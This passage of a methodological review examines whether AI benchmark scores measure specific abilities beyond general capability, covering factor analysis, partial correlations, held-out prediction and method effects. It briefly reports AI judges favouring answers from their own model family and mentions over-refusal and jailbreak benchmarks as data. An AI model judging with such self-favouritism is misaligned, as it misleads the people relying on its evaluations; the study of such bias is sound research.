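Item response theory usually relies on thousands of test-takers, while studies of AI have far more questions than models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions, especially when there were few models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

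Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this problem in their own data. They split their models into halves, chose the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those questions' discrimination in the other. On average, the questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

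The broad pattern in BenchMIRT is better supported than its details. Correlations of 0.90 and 0.06 with the same dimension, over 100 models, are too far apart for ordinary sampling error to explain. A claim that one particular question measures safety better than another would need more evidence.

### Whether the correlations will last

Another commenter on LessWrong, shash42, objected that a capability correlation reflects how companies have trained models so far more than the benchmark itself. Newer models are more capable but may also have had more safety training, which alone would make safety scores rise with capability. If companies start removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's negative correlation could become positive without any change to the questions. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received more safety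 training.

adamk largely accepted this. The correlations, he replied, depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and adamk and colleagues don't claim that they will hold for stronger models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow. He also suggested calculating them within one class of models, meaning models that companies trained with similar techniques. The study itself recommends reassessing benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

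Ren and colleagues' own data show how much training can matter. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which haven't had instruction tuning:

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | −0.655 | −0.182 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | −0.792 | −0.314 |
| BBQ, ambiguous half | 0.308 | −0.373 |
| BBQ, disambiguated half | 0.836 | 0.768 |
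| Sycophancy | −0.656 | −0.668 |

Stronger base models did much worse on HarmBench, presumably because they were better at carrying out harmful requests and had little training to refuse them. This relation was much weaker among chat models. In BenchMIRT, which includes newer models, HarmBench's correlation with general reasoning is positive, at 0.32. The two studies measured capability differently, so the change of sign isn't conclusive, but we would expect it if developers of stronger models had also improved their refusal training.

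This weakens the advice to leave capability-correlated problems to capability researchers. If a safety score rises with capability only because companies put more safety work into their most capable models, it will stop rising when that work stops. To tell whether capability or safety work causes the rise, researchers need to compare models that differ in capability but not in safety training, such as models of different sizes that received the same training.

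The age of the models is another limitation. BenchMIRT's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues' are older still. A benchmark's correlation with capability can change a lot even without new training methods. In Wang and colleagues' study, the correlation between MMLU and recognising harmless records was 0.85 across the first nine models tested, but fell to 0.16 once they had tested 20.

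## Economic, translated and out-of-distribution benchmarks

The studies of creativity and safety tests used exam scores or indices as proxies for general capability. Researchers studying other benchmarks have used different controls, such as a model's release date, its size or its performance on familiar data. Some also replace the correlation with a prediction, measuring how accurately the other scores predict a held-out benchmark.

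### Benchmarks of paid work

Several recent benchmarks imitate paid work, and companies consult them when choosing a model. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) introduces inexpensive benchmarks for individual occupations and finds that they predict scores on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, better than generic capability benchmarks do. But the paper compares raw correlations over ten models, so this is the same kind of check as Qiu and Hu's for PACE.

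Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* uses more data and removes the effect of release date. It analyses a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with 12 benchmarks. Four of them are economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (customer service). The other eight cover knowledge, science, coding, long documents and following instructions. The main analysis uses the 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

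Zhu adapted Kearns's method by adjusting for release date instead of model size, which companies rarely publish for their leading models. He regressed each of the 12 benchmarks on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The correlations among the residuals are therefore partial correlations, controlling for release date. This adjustment also removes any real progress that came with newer models.

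When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Removing release date lowered this to 59.6%. The fall of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold he had set in advance, which he acknowledges was based partly on a misreading of Kearns's results. The near miss matters little, because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7. The 74.5% share is also unstable, since keeping one configuration per model raised it to 90.2%, even though this removed only seven rows.

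### How many factors to keep

Zhu's main structural question was whether the economic benchmarks have a factor of their own once release date is removed. He first had to decide how many factors the data support. He used parallel analysis, a method from 1965 that *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes roughly as follows:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one component, and together they add up to the number of benchmarks.
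2. Generate random, uncorrelated data for the same number of models and benchmarks, and calculate the eigenvalues again. Repeat this many times.
3. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues in the random data.
4. Do the same for the second factor, then the third, and stop at the first one that fails.

An older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but in a small pool chance alone often produces such values. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second factor had an eigenvalue of 1.49. It would have passed the older rule, but it fell below the 1.92 required under parallel analysis.

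In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 required, but the second was only 0.91, below the required 1.57. Parallel analysis also kept only one factor after he removed release date, so by the rule he had set in advance there is no separate economic factor.

However, this test had little chance of finding a second factor. The first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of a total of 12, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven, and the second would need nearly two-thirds of that to pass. If the four economic benchmarks gave identical results and every other pair correlated at 0.75, the first eigenvalue would be 9.51, about the same as Zhu's, but the second would be only 0.74. Testing more models wouldn't help, because the threshold never falls below 1. Removing the effect of release date should lower the correlations, which makes a second factor easier to find. But if the other pairs then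 correlated at 0.6, four identical economic benchmarks would still produce a second eigenvalue of only 1.15.

The problem is that the random data give every benchmark a full unit of independent variance, while in the real data the general factor accounts for most of each benchmark's variance. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses this effect, called shadowing, and a "deflated" version of parallel analysis that Dobriban and Owen proposed to deal with it. Zhu used the standard version.

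Ninety-six configurations are also few for this method. In the simulations of *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020), parallel analysis was reliable in all 36 conditions with 1,000 observations, but in only 14 of the 36 with 100. (Reliable here means finding the right number of components at least 95% of the time. The simulated data had gaps, unlike Zhu's.)

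Zhu also looked at the three-factor solution, which he labels exploratory because parallel analysis doesn't support it. After he removed release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one factor, at 0.50 or more. But this factor isn't specific to paid work, because Terminal-Bench Hard, which he had classed as scientific coding, also loaded mainly on it (0.82), as did AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers (0.69).

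### Predicting a held-out benchmark

Zhu's second test asks whether several factors predict an economic benchmark better than one overall index does. For each economic benchmark, the procedure is:

1. Set the benchmark aside as the target, which leaves eleven others.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and hold one group out.
3. Fit a three-factor model to the eleven benchmarks, using only the other four groups.
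4. On the same four groups, fit one regression that predicts the target from the average of the eleven scores, and another that predicts it from the three factor scores.
5. Predict the target for the held-out group with both regressions and record the squared errors.
6. Hold out each of the other groups in turn, then compare the average errors.

Step 3 has to use only the four groups. Otherwise, the held-out configurations would influence the factor weights that help predict them, and the prediction errors would look too small.

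The main results use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the weights towards zero to reduce overfitting:

| Target | Reduction in squared error with three factors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

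The targets are standardised, so 0.037 is 3.7% of their variance. The average index explained 77.1% of the variance in held-out scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. With one configuration per model, the reduction was almost the same, at 0.038. Models from the same developer could still be in both the fitted and held-out groups, so this doesn't test prediction for an unfamiliar family of models.

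The advantage of three factors over the index depends on the type of regression. It was 0.036 with elastic net, another linear method. With two methods that combine many decision trees, three factors did much worse than the index, by 0.23 (random forest) and 0.18 (gradient boosting). I don't think this is strong evidence against the linear result. The tree methods predicted less accurately than ridge regression even with the index alone, and splitting general capability across three inputs probably makes it harder for a tree to recover from 96 cases. But Zhu's plan didn't specify a method, and he chose ridge regression later because it had the lowest error.

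### Why the two tests disagree

A small group of benchmarks can share enough variance to improve predictions but too little to count as a separate factor. Suppose the four economic benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.90 and all other pairs correlate at 0.75. The second eigenvalue is then 0.54, so parallel analysis would reject an economic factor however many models we tested. But if we predicted one economic benchmark by giving extra weight to the other three, we would explain 87% of its variance, compared with 80% using a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks.

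In the same example, a real economic ability would produce a gain of 0.07 for the economic benchmarks in Zhu's prediction test but only 0.007 for the others, to which the extra information is irrelevant. Zhu actually found that the three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and the average gain over all eight was 0.048, compared with 0.037 for the economic ones. He didn't calculate intervals for the eight, so their larger average gain could be due to chance. But the gain clearly isn't confined to economic benchmarks, so it can't be evidence that they measure an economic ability.

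Zhu concludes that the 12 benchmarks together contain some structure that a single index misses. This is less certain than it sounds, because his index gives equal weight to the eleven benchmarks it averages. Suppose these benchmarks share only general capability, with six loading on it at 0.97 and five at 0.75. An index with the best weights would rely mostly on the six. For a target with a loading of 0.97, it would beat the plain average by 0.016, nearly half of Zhu's gain, even though no second ability is involved. A model with several factors can find these better weights. Zhu tried two, three, four and five factors, with gains of 0.021, 0.037, 0.058 and 0.059, but the natural comparison would be a one-factor model. His predictors include "the first factor only", which explained 11% of the variance, but this seems to be one of the three rotated factors and not a general factor fitted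 by itself.

Other data give better evidence of a second dimension. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. They hid some scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two factors and rose with more. The first factor was general capability, and the second separated coding and long-document benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics benchmarks. That division doesn't correspond to economic and academic work either.

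Leave-one-benchmark-out prediction also favours benchmarks that resemble others in the set. If a new benchmark measured an ability that none of the other eleven needed, no combination of them could predict it, and it would fail the test because it measured something new. Zhu recognises this and recommends an external criterion for such benchmarks. He also notes that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

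### Translated benchmarks

Thellmann and colleagues have an external criterion, because their targets are exams and quizzes written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Their regressions measure what machine-translated MMLU adds to a prediction from model size and reading comprehension in the same language. These are the results for all seven pairings:

| Native benchmark | Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) | *R*² from controls | Gain from translated MMLU | Partial correlation |
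|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 0.94 |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 0.83 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 0.79 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 0.73 |
| Estonian exams (smaller set) | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 0.57 |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 0.43 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.23 |

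(Kendall's τ is usually lower than the other rank correlations in earlier sections, because it compares models two at a time.)

Translated MMLU ranks the models much as the Danish citizenship tests do. But model size and reading comprehension already explain 95% of the variance in citizenship test scores, and translated MMLU adds less than 1%. This gain is no longer statistically significant when Cohere's, Meta's or Alibaba's models are left out. Without the controls, the similar rankings would suggest that translated MMLU could substitute for the citizenship tests.

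In the first four rows, the result stayed significant whichever model family Thellmann and colleagues left out. They suggest that translated MMLU works best when the native exam covers similar subjects. The Swedish exams fit this well, as about 85% of their questions are in subjects that map onto MMLU's categories. But the partial correlation is still 0.79 for the Norwegian quiz, where most questions require local or cultural knowledge.

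The facts about Sweden are the only target with no significant gain. They are also the only one that requires models to write an answer instead of choosing one, so the results don't show whether content or format is responsible. The smaller Estonian set has only 224 questions, so a model's score can easily be off by three percentage points.

Model size and reading comprehension are weak controls for general capability, and MMLU is itself a common measure of general capability. The gains could therefore come from general knowledge unrelated to the language. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues added each model's score on the English version of the same questions as a third control. This is a strong check because the English and translated versions have the same content and format. The gain for the Swedish exams fell only from 0.128 to 0.105, and six of the seven gains were significant.

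It doesn't exclude every effect of capability. The models range from 0.36 to 123 billion parameters, and seven have at most 1.7 billion. Models this small probably guess many answers, so scores would stay near the guessing level until models reach a certain size and then rise. A linear regression can't fit that bend, and any part of the bend that the controls miss would appear in both the translated and the native multiple-choice scores. Repeating the regressions without the smallest models would show how much this affects the results.

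### Performance on unfamiliar data

A model trained on one dataset may do well on similar data but fail on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from another source. Researchers often test for this failure with a single out-of-distribution dataset. Boglioni and colleagues asked whether a good result on one such dataset predicts a good result on another.

They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used at most 128 training examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. During training, they repeatedly saved the model and tested it on the dataset it was learning from and seven others. Each saved version, or checkpoint, is a data point.

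Accuracy on all eight datasets tends to rise as the model learns the task, so the raw correlations would be positive for that reason alone. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations that control for accuracy on the familiar dataset. A positive partial correlation means that when the model does better on one unfamiliar dataset than its accuracy on the familiar dataset predicts, it tends to do so on the other unfamiliar dataset too.

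The correlation remains positive for some pairs of datasets but is negative for others. For the same pair, it can also be positive in one model and negative in another. Boglioni and colleagues found no clear trend with model size, model family or training dataset. A good result on one unfamiliar dataset is therefore poor evidence that a model generalises well overall. For example, the largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs on which guessing would give 50%.

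Comparing a model only with itself keeps its size, developer and original training data constant, so none of these can produce the correlation. But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a run has far fewer independent data points than checkpoints. Some of the variation may also have little to do with ability. With 128 examples, all four OPT models averaged between 46% and 51% on PAWS. When a model is guessing, its accuracy can change just because it answers "yes" more often. If two datasets have different shares of "yes" answers, accuracy on them could then move in opposite directions and produce a negative correlation. The inconsistent signs of the correlations are good evidence against a stable relation between these datasets, but weaker evidence that the models have several separate abilities to generalise.

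### When held-out prediction is better than a coefficient

The four analyses control for different things and can detect different relations:

| Study | Data points | Control | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, factor analysis | 96 configurations | Release date | A large group of benchmarks with much in common beyond the general factor |
| Zhu, prediction | 96 configurations | Average of the other benchmarks | Any information in the other benchmarks that a plain average loses |
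| Thellmann and colleagues | 29 models | Size and reading comprehension | What one test adds to the prediction of one target |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Checkpoints of one model | Accuracy on familiar data | Whether two scores rise and fall together during training |

Held-out prediction is most useful when a study has many predictors or an unknown number of factors. If we fit and evaluate a regression on the same models, even a useless predictor produces a gain. For the facts about Sweden, a useless predictor would produce an average gain of 0.025, most of the observed 0.035. On held-out models, it would usually increase the error slightly.

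Predictive accuracy is also a suitable test for studies that aim to reduce the cost of running benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) judges methods by how well they predict a model's results on 112 tasks it has not yet attempted. A statistical model with a general factor and three others predicted these results better than a one-dimensional one did. After 16 well-chosen questions, its average error was below seven percentage points. With 1,024 questions, a separate regression for each task was more accurate still, even though it makes no assumptions about abilities, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a statistical model's factors are real.

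Holding models out protects against overfitting, but it does not remove general capability, so a test that measures only general capability can still predict a held-out target well. The comparison is only as good as the index or proxy the test is compared against. If the index is imperfect, a second measure of the same capability can improve the prediction, just as an imperfect proxy creates false specificity.

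Randomly held-out groups usually contain close relatives of the models used for fitting, which makes their scores easier to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set a harder task by predicting the scores of 27 models from data that predated each model's release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.8 points, about the same as in their random splits. A correlation calculated once over a fixed pool of models can't show whether the relation will hold for the next generation.

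For one test, one target and one proxy, a partial correlation or a specificity is usually the better choice. It uses every model, keeps its sign and comes with a standard interval. The smallest creativity targets have only 18 models, so each of five held-out groups would contain three or four, and a single unusual model could determine the result.

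## What a remaining correlation may be measuring

If a test still correlates with its target after we remove general capability, the two have something else in common, but the calculation doesn't show what. In the earlier equations, *S* stood for a specific ability, but the algebra would be the same if *S* were skill at multiple-choice questions, an AI judge's preferences, practice on similar tasks or one developer's priorities. Psychologists call a correlation that comes from a shared format or scoring rule a method effect.

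### Shared formats

Suppose a test and a target have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 on *G*, and each also has a loading of 0.3 on their common answer format. Even if we control for *G* perfectly, specificity is 0.21, all of it due to the format. If we instead control for a capability proxy with the same format, with loadings of 0.95 on *G* and 0.3 on the format, specificity falls to 0.02. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, so controlling for it should remove much of the correlation that two multiple-choice benchmarks owe to their format, but it can't remove correlation that arises because both benchmarks are graded by an AI model.

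The best evidence on formats comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended too much on how models formatted their answers.

For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. They used a partial Mantel test, which regresses the correlation of each pair of benchmarks on two variables, one for concept and one for format. The *p*-values come from shuffling the benchmarks, because each benchmark appears in many pairs and the pairs aren't independent. These are the regression coefficients:

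| How the formats were divided | Shared format | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact match, or free response with an AI judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| AI judge, or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, the coefficients for concept and format are both significant, but the one for format is twice as large. With two formats, concept has no positive effect. One refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SGBench, ranks models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks that use an AI judge.

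Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in benchmarks of social bias. A gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed better than two different tests of gender bias did. The two gender tests should have agreed better if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias.

However, they did not remove the general factor, and this may exaggerate the effect of format. General capability makes reasoning and comprehension benchmarks correlate strongly despite their different labels, and this lowers the coefficient for concept. Refusal depends much less on capability. If AI judges are used mostly for the refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks with the same format will often be either two capability tests or two refusal tests, and both kinds of pair would correlate well whatever the format.

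They suggest that future work regress every benchmark on the first principal component and repeat the analysis on the residuals. Subtracting a component can create negative correlations, which averaged about −0.25 across Krakauer's five benchmarks. With 48 benchmarks of roughly equal weight, the average would be only about −0.02, so the proposal is sound for a collection of this size.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question. For each pair, they predicted held-out answers twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this chance by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. The gain was slightly larger, 0.016,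 when both tested reasoning. On this evidence, a reasoning benchmark is no easier to distinguish from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

A reasoning test with positive specificity for a reasoning target may therefore have equally high specificity for a knowledge target. Researchers can check this by calculating both. If the two figures are similar, they are evidence that the test measures something beyond the capability proxy, but not that it measures reasoning in particular.

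### AI judges and their relatives

AI judges can also favour particular models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) make 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers. The obvious measure of favouritism compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, so it mostly reflected how good each family's answers were.

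Awuni and colleagues instead held the answering family fixed and compared the judges. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for measures of quality, including people's blind ratings, barely changed the result. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

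A rubric may not stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect.

This kind of bias produces specificity only if it affects both the test and the target. EQ-Bench uses Claude Sonnet as its judge, so it may overrate Claude models. A creativity test that also used Claude as its judge would overrate the same models, which would make the two correlate. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) has no judge, so this bias can't explain its specificity of 0.53 for EQ-Bench unless Claude models also happen to choose more distant words.

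### Practice on the task

Models also differ in how much their training resembled a given benchmark. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed much of this difference by fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They used 24 benchmarks and 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average rank agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. After fine-tuning, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance.

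Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark scores may reflect how much each model has trained on similar tasks. If so, a positive specificity could simply mean that some developers prepared their models for both the test and the target.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a mathematics model from the Qwen family with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. The further training appeared to add 27 percentage points on average. But when Wang and Heckel first let every model practise on the benchmark's questions, with only one correct answer supplied, the gap almost vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model, kept its lead.

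Unequal practice can also hide a real relation. In Zhang and colleagues' original scores, the agreement between two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, was 0.55, no higher than between mathematics and most other subjects. After equal practice, it rose to 0.84, while agreement between mathematics and the other subjects was only 0.66 to 0.77. This is one pair of benchmarks, but it shows that low specificity, like high specificity, can be an artefact of preparation.

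### One developer's priorities

A developer's choices can appear as a dimension of ability, as in the second component of Epoch AI's data. Its positive weights include The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), in which models operate a computer. Its negative weights include VideoMME (−0.35), which tests video understanding, and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

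Claude models also do better on Arena's creative-writing rating than their MMLU-Pro scores predict. OSWorld could have positive specificity for creative writing because Anthropic has worked on both computer use and writing, even if the two skills are unrelated.

The effect can be large. Suppose seven models in a pool of 40 come from one developer and average two within-developer standard deviations above the rest on both the test and the target's residual. If test and residual are otherwise unrelated, they will still correlate at 0.37, nearly as high as PACE's specificity of 0.41 for Arena. An advantage of one standard deviation would produce a correlation of only 0.13.

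We can check for this by subtracting each developer's average from both the test scores and the residuals, then correlating what is left. A relation that persists among models from the same developer can't come from differences between developers. The subtraction also removes any scoring advantage that an AI judge gives equally to all models of one family. However, a pool with ten developers loses nine degrees of freedom, and developers with only one model drop out of the comparison.

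The possible meanings of the remaining correlation also depend on why the general component exists. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, where a single ability governs every task, the residual contains no separate abilities, so a positive specificity must come from an imperfect proxy, a method effect, uneven practice or chance. In its "contingent" world, where abilities are unrelated, the residual can contain a real ability, but it also contains each developer's priorities, so specificity reflects both.

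Zhang and colleagues' experiment partly fits both descriptions. Practice on one benchmark can change the rankings a lot, as we would expect if each ability has to be trained separately. But once every model has had the same practice, a single factor explains most of the differences, perhaps because some models learn better than others from any training data.

Epoch AI proposes testing the deep explanation with a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still rose with general capability, separate work on each ability could not easily explain the rise. However, outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

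### When raw validity is enough

A test with low specificity can still be useful. A company choosing a model for creative writing needs to know which model will write well, regardless of whether that skill is specific to writing or comes from general capability.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected benefit of choosing the top scorer on a test is proportional to the test's validity. For a choice among 20 models, it is 1.87 standard deviations times the validity. Here are the results for Arena's creative-writing rating, using the correlations that Schapiro and colleagues report:

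| Basis for the choice | Correlation with the Arena rating | Expected rating of the chosen model, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Associates Test (RAT) | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| PACE | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| MMLU-Pro and PACE together | 0.90 | 1.69 |

The RAT would help a company that had no other scores. But MMLU-Pro would help more, and adding PACE to it would improve the company's choice only slightly. Raw validity is therefore enough to make a test useful, but a test that mostly tracks capability may add little to capability scores that are already public.

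This calculation assumes that the 20 models differ as much as those in the study. Leading models differ less, so a test that predicts by measuring general capability will be much less useful to a company choosing among them. Among models with the same MMLU-Pro score, the RAT would correlate with the Arena rating at only about 0.2, and PACE at about 0.5.

Raw validity can also disappear when developers start training for the test. A greedy program can beat both people and language models at the DAT, so a developer could raise a model's score without improving its writing. A test with high specificity has the same problem, because validity and specificity are both calculated from how models differed before anyone had a reason to raise the score.

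### Abilities that overlap with general capability

A test can also have low specificity because the ability it measures is largely general capability. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* gives some evidence that creativity is such an ability. It defines creativity as novelty multiplied by quality and ranks 26 open models by the quality of their answers on 15 benchmarks. The rankings agreed better with Arena's creative-writing ranking when they were based on the items with the rarest wording. This was true of ordinary benchmarks as well as creativity benchmarks, so voters who judge creative writing may partly be rewarding the ability to do any unusual task well. Regressing out capability would remove much of that ability, which is the over-control described earlier.

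Whether low specificity counts against a test thus depends on how separate the ability should be from general capability, which a correlation can't show. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers need a theory of how abilities relate before they can interpret benchmark scores as measures of them. The idea comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who called such a theory a nomological network.

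Freiesleben compares this approach with two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding at present, because researchers who study the inside of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers, rather than for anything as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben considers this approach sensible but says it gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

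In a nomological network, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben recommends the following procedure:

1. Describe the ability as a weighted set of narrow tasks, and state how it should relate to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for the ability, and compare its correlations with the ones the theory predicts.
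4. Where they conflict, revise either the benchmarks or the theory.

His example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places reasoning alongside abilities such as working memory, beneath a general factor that makes them all correlate. A reasoning test that did not correlate with general capability would conflict with this theory, however high its specificity. The expected level of specificity should therefore come from the theory, and a low figure is a failure only if the theory predicted a higher one.

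Freiesleben acknowledges that a theory of human abilities may not hold for language models. In his example, he also expects reasoning and emotional intelligence to be uncorrelated. I doubt raw benchmark scores would show this, since general capability makes nearly all of them correlate. A more realistic prediction is that the two are uncorrelated once we control for capability.

The fourth step is the hardest, because a failed prediction doesn't show whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. This is reasonable, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark will never find out if the theory is wrong.

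Borsboom objects to the whole approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if an ability causes the scores, it should also produce the expected correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. But several causes could produce the same correlations, and researchers need other kinds of evidence to determine which one did.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

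One kind of evidence is a relation that holds across targets with different scoring methods. For creative writing, the DAT's specificity is significant both for Arena, where people vote, and for the two benchmarks that AI models grade, so the quirks of one judge can't explain all three results. But a developer's priorities could, because a company that trains its models to write well will do better on all three.

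Campbell and Fiske's full design measures several abilities by each of several methods. For example, people and an AI judge could both grade the same models' stories and the same models' explanations of scientific ideas. If the AI judge's story grades agree more with people's story grades than with its own explanation grades, the grades depend more on the ability than on the judge. Existing benchmarks rarely allow this comparison, because each uses its own tasks and scoring. The design is worth the effort for safety tests too, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that how safe a model appears can depend on whether it chooses an answer or writes one.

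Pairs of benchmarks that a theory predicts will be uncorrelated or negatively correlated are also informative, because general capability and shared methods tend to produce positive correlations. One such pair is a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. Like Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, Desai and colleagues found that models that scored high on one kind tended to score low on the other. Desai and colleagues also found that modeling a separate ability for each benchmark improved predictions of the answers more for this pairing (0.062) than for two refusal benchmarks (0.021).

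Both the DAT and Hivemind, the benchmark of variety across repeated answers, use distances between embeddings. If this shared method were enough to produce a correlation, the DAT should have positive specificity for Hivemind, but its specificity is −0.01. This is only modest evidence against a method effect, because the number of models is small and the two benchmarks use different embeddings.

### Changing one ability and observing the scores

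Interventions provide a more direct test than correlations across models. If a benchmark depends on an ability, damaging that ability in a model should lower its score. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried this with ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of a text:

1. They used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability.
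2. For each ability, they estimated how much every parameter of a model mattered to its performance on those questions.
3. They set the most important 1.024% of the parameters to zero, counting only those in the layers that process each word separately (the MLP layers).
4. They ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks and measured the loss of accuracy.

The ability impact score is the loss in accuracy divided by how far the undamaged model's accuracy was above chance. A score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance, and 0 means the damage made no difference.

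The results often did not match the benchmarks' labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction. GSM8K depended more on long-term knowledge and on understanding how things in a text relate than on quantitative reasoning.

But the damage may not have been specific to the named abilities. After Kim and colleagues removed the parameters for quantitative reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact score of 0.04. Accuracy on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, fell from 17.9% to 13.6%, a score of 0.24. Losing quantitative reasoning probably doesn't explain why the impact on factual recall was six times as large. More likely, the parameters also store knowledge, or the model's few correct answers on Natural Questions are easy to disrupt.

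*Benchmark Profiling* identified the parameters using questions that ten experts matched to the intended ability 92.2% of the time, but all the questions are multiple-choice. Parameters that help a model handle that format could therefore appear important for every ability, so a method effect can enter an intervention too. A good control would be to remove the parameters that matter for multiple-choice questions of all kinds and compare the losses. The study also covers only three models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, and outsiders can't apply the method to models whose weights are secret.

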